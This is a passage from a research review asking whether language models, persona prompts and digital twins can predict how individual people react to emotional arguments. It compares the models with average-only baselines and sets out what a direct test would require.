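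Readers found arguments more convincing when they felt trust (a correlation of 0.58) or relief (0.51), and when the argument seemed pleasant (0.58) or familiar (0.34). They found arguments less convincing when they felt anger (−0.22) or thought that the argument's statements violated laws or social norms (−0.50). Fear made no clear difference, although texts that evoked fear were more convincing in Chen and colleagues' study of fallacies. These correlations don't show which reaction came first. The link with trust is also unsurprising, because trusting an argument is very close to finding it convincing.

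Greschner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used the collection to test three language models in *Categorical Emotions or Appraisals*. Each model predicted the ratings from the argument alone, from the argument and the emotion the reader had reported, and from the argument and the reader's 15 appraisals. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Information in the prompt | Mistral-Small | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
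|---|---|---|---|
| Argument only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Argument and reader's emotion | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Argument and reader's appraisals | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Appraisals helped two of the three models more than emotions did, but they made Gemma's predictions worse. On average over the three models, emotions did slightly better (0.38 versus 0.36), although the researchers write that appraisals consistently help more.

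Readers reported both kinds of information after hearing the argument, so in practice a model would have to predict these reactions too. These models did this poorly. Their predictions of the 15 appraisals had an average correlation of about 0.1 with the readers' answers. They did best on pleasantness (about 0.31) and had no success predicting whether the argument had negative consequences for the reader. When they had to choose the reader's main emotion from a list of 11, their macro F1 was between 0.12 and 0.14. A model that ignored the arguments could expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

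The prompts contained no information about individual readers, only a question about how convincing "a person" would find the argument. A model therefore had no basis for predicting different reactions from the five readers, and these results don't show that models are unable to do so. ContArgA contains each reader's stance and personality, and adding these to the prompt would be an obvious next experiment.

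### Persona prompts and digital twins

A persona prompt gives a model a person's traits or past answers and asks it to respond as that person. A short one might describe a 34-year-old nurse who lives in Leeds and votes Labour. A digital twin is a simulation built from detailed records of one real person.

The best-studied twins come from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people in the US who answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each participant's full persona is about 128,000 characters long, roughly the length of a novella. In a first test, the twins predicted answers that the researchers had left out of the personas with 72% accuracy. This was 88% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers when asked again, which is treated here as the upper limit.

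Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, then tested the twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Accuracy was again high, at 75%, but the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was only 0.197.

These results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Accuracy here is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. Suppose five people rate Gideon's speech from 1 to 5. One forecaster predicts the average rating for everyone, and a model predicts a separate rating for each person.

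| | Ada | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Average for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 75% |

The average-only forecast is more accurate, but it doesn't show who liked the speech. The model overestimates every rating by one point but ranks the five people in the correct order, with a correlation of 1. A campaign choosing which voters to send an emotional leaflet would do much better with the model.

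A correlation can be misleading if researchers calculate it across speeches instead of across people. If three speeches have average ratings of 2, 3 and 4, most people will like the third more than the first. Predictions that repeat these averages will therefore correlate well with most people's ratings, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the individuals.

Twins that mostly give typical answers can therefore score well on accuracy. In the study by Peng and colleagues, random answers were 63% accurate, and twins given only 14 demographic facts were not significantly less accurate than twins given the full persona. For one outcome, a rating of how little control people felt they had, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

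A correlation of 0.197 is low, but the twins achieved it without any human answers to the new questions. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need answers from about 180 participants in the new study to do as well.

### The average-only baseline

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked whether published simulations predict individuals better than the average-only forecast. They first reviewed 52 papers that apply such simulations. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six included the average-only forecast.

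The analysis covered four public datasets. Two are Twin-2K-500 and the new studies by Peng and colleagues. The third is a survey from the 2016 US election, and the fourth, SocSci210, is a collection of social science experiments, 40 of which the model had not seen in training. For each person and question, the baseline was the average answer of the other participants. Accuracy scores can be compared only within a dataset, because the datasets use different scoring rules.

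| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Average-only accuracy | Spread of model's answers (people = 1) | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies with twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 0.99 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 0.49 | 1.8% |

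The average-only forecast was more accurate in all four. In the researchers' reconstruction of the original test on Twin-2K-500, it reached 93% of the human ceiling and the twins reached 89%. The last column gives the squared correlation between people's departures from the average answer and those the model predicted. The 4.4% figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, close to the one Peng and colleagues reported.

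The baseline is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which a team using a model to avoid running a survey would not have. Models could still be useful to such a team, but the comparison shows that their accuracy is no evidence that their predictions reflect anything about particular people.

In three of the datasets, the models' answers varied much less than people's did. This is a fault in a simulated electorate, which should contain as many enthusiasts and sceptics as the real one. But when little is known about each person, predictions close to the average have smaller errors. With a correlation of 0.21, the predictions with the smallest squared error would have only about 0.21 times the spread of the human answers. The twins' answers had 0.63 times the human spread, which is too narrow to reproduce a population but wider than is best for predicting individuals.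 In the election survey, the model matched the human spread almost exactly but still did worse than the baseline, so the right spread isn't enough for accurate prediction.

### What the personas miss

Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in people's departures from the average was stable and 39% was noise, so noise alone would not explain the models' poor results. The estimate is based on 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, about four weeks apart.

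Stable differences between people can be general or specific to a question. For example, Ada may rate all speeches more generously than others do, or only speeches about animals. General differences accounted for 6 of the 61 percentage points, and question-specific differences for the other 55. The model recovered about a third of the general differences but only a tenth of the specific ones, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the specific ones. For emotional appeals, this means a model may correctly predict that Ada is easily moved in general but fail to predict that she is moved by stolen dogs and not by rising rents.

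Richer personas helped only slightly. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of individual differences with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Telling the model to reason step by step did not improve the results, nor did using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The full record did contain relevant information, because the figure fell to almost zero when the researchers assigned each participant's predictions to someone else.

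The gain may be small because the persona lacks the information needed for a particular question, or because the model does not use that information well. A simple regression using the same records explained 9.0% of the differences, twice as much as GPT-4.1, but it had the advantage of also learning from other participants' answers to the question. The persona's relevance to the question seems to matter as well. In Twin-2K-500, the question-specific differences that the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation on questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. Reactions to political arguments might be relatively easy to predict if they depend mainly on what someone already supports, but this study did not test arguments.

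### Predicting groups instead of individuals

Simulations have done better with groups than with individuals. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half saw each headline with an AI system's label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models answered the same questions after being given short personas describing each participant's politics and, where available, demographics.

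GPT-5.2 came close to the human pattern. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side, and the difference was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2. The labels had a similarly small overall effect on both sets of ratings. Their effects on the average rating of each headline in each political group had a correlation of 0.86 between people and GPT-5.2. The smaller models were less reliable. Llama 3.2 3B showed no preference for its persona's side and greatly exaggerated the effect of the labels.

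This is good evidence that a recent model can reproduce how groups update their beliefs, at least in a simple setting. Some of the correlation probably comes from the labels themselves, since it is easy to guess that people will lower their ratings of headlines marked as inaccurate. The averages also don't show whether the model predicted any single participant's rating correctly.

A model that gets group averages right does not necessarily reproduce the variety within a group. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 young adults said which brand of instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions, and how many packs. Several models predicted the choice of brand well. For the number of packs, however, a forecast that ignored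 the promotion and used the distribution of all human answers combined came closer to the human distribution than any model did. The best model was more than twice as far from the human distribution as this forecast.

That forecast was hard to beat because it used the human answers themselves and the promotions had only modest effects on people. More surprisingly, asking the models to reason before answering made their answers match people's less well on average. Moon and colleagues suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its range of answers. Someone testing an emotional leaflet could therefore get a decent estimate of the average response but a poor estimate of how many people will love or hate it.

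### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Training might convey enough about a person if prompts can't. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. In the new studies, its answers had 93% of the human spread, up from 63%. But the question-specific differences it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation, so the model gave more varied answers but more often assigned them to the wrong people. The typical error in its estimates of the averages also rose from 9 to 20 points on a 100-point scale.

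Fine-tuning on experiments in SocSci210 improved predictions of individual differences in those experiments but not in new ones. One fine-tuned version explained 7.6% of individual differences in the experiments used for training but only 0.7% in new ones, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary GPT-4o-mini on the new experiments.

*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes Anacreon, a system developed for the company Semilattice. Anacreon sorts people's public writing into about 400 clusters of similar authors and trains a separate add-on to a Gemma model for each cluster. Before answering a question, each model writes a "chain of emotion", a short account of the feelings and appraisals that the question evokes. Of these systems, Anacreon is the closest to appraisal theory. It reached an accuracy of 0.775 on a test about small merchants who take card payments.

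The average-only forecast beat the twins on this same kind of accuracy, and Dahiya acknowledges that a model can score well on it while understating the differences between people. Each add-on also represents a cluster rather than a person, and a language model extracted the test answers from what people had written. The score therefore doesn't show that the system can tell one merchant from another, or that the chain of emotion helps it do so.

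A person's own judgments of similar material may be more useful than long personas or current fine-tuning. People's earlier answers to the same questions were by far the best predictor in Twin-2K-500. It is unclear how far this advantage extends to new questions, and a campaign with a new leaflet has no earlier answers about it.

### What a direct test would need

Only the work by Lukin and colleagues and the two ContArgA studies concern emotion in arguments. The evidence on personas, twins and fine-tuning comes from surveys and from experiments on other subjects, so it may not apply to emotional appeals. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study by Peng and colleagues, lists distortions that could matter for such appeals. The twins were more rational than their human counterparts and tended to give stereotyped answers. A twin that is too rational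 might underestimate how strongly a frightening speech affects the person it models. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, reports that richer personas can make simulated answers more progressive, which would distort simulated reactions to political speeches.

Some direct evidence comes from research on persuasion that does not focus on emotion. Greschner, Weber and Klinger cite a 2024 study by Rescala and colleagues in which language models did as well as people at predicting which arguments would convince someone with given demographics and beliefs. If people are bad at this task, a model could match them and still be wrong about most individuals.

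Existing collections of arguments have few judgments from each person. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes several collections with only three or four judgments per argument. In Chen and Eger's 2026 study of justified emotion, each rater judged about 20 argument-context pairs on average. Each ContArgA participant judged two arguments per session and at most about 80 in total.

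Twenty judgments are probably too few to measure how emotion affects one reader. Suppose people choose the more emotional of two otherwise comparable arguments half the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 pairs per person, chance gives each measured rate a standard error of about 11 points, so only 44% of the variance in measured rates would reflect real differences between people. With 100 pairs, 80% would. Measuring which subjects or emotions move someone, rather than their general response to emotion, would take still more pairs.

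Participants should also judge some pairs twice, as in Twin-2K-500. Several dozen people should judge each pair so that researchers can compare the model with a reliable average.

A model that knows a person's stance may predict her ratings well without knowing anything about her response to emotion. If it knows that Ada supports a bill, for example, it can predict that she will prefer arguments in its favour. Researchers can largely remove this advantage by comparing her ratings of a plain and an emotional version of the same argument, collected on different days. The model would then have to predict how much her rating differs between the two versions, and whether it differs more than another person's.
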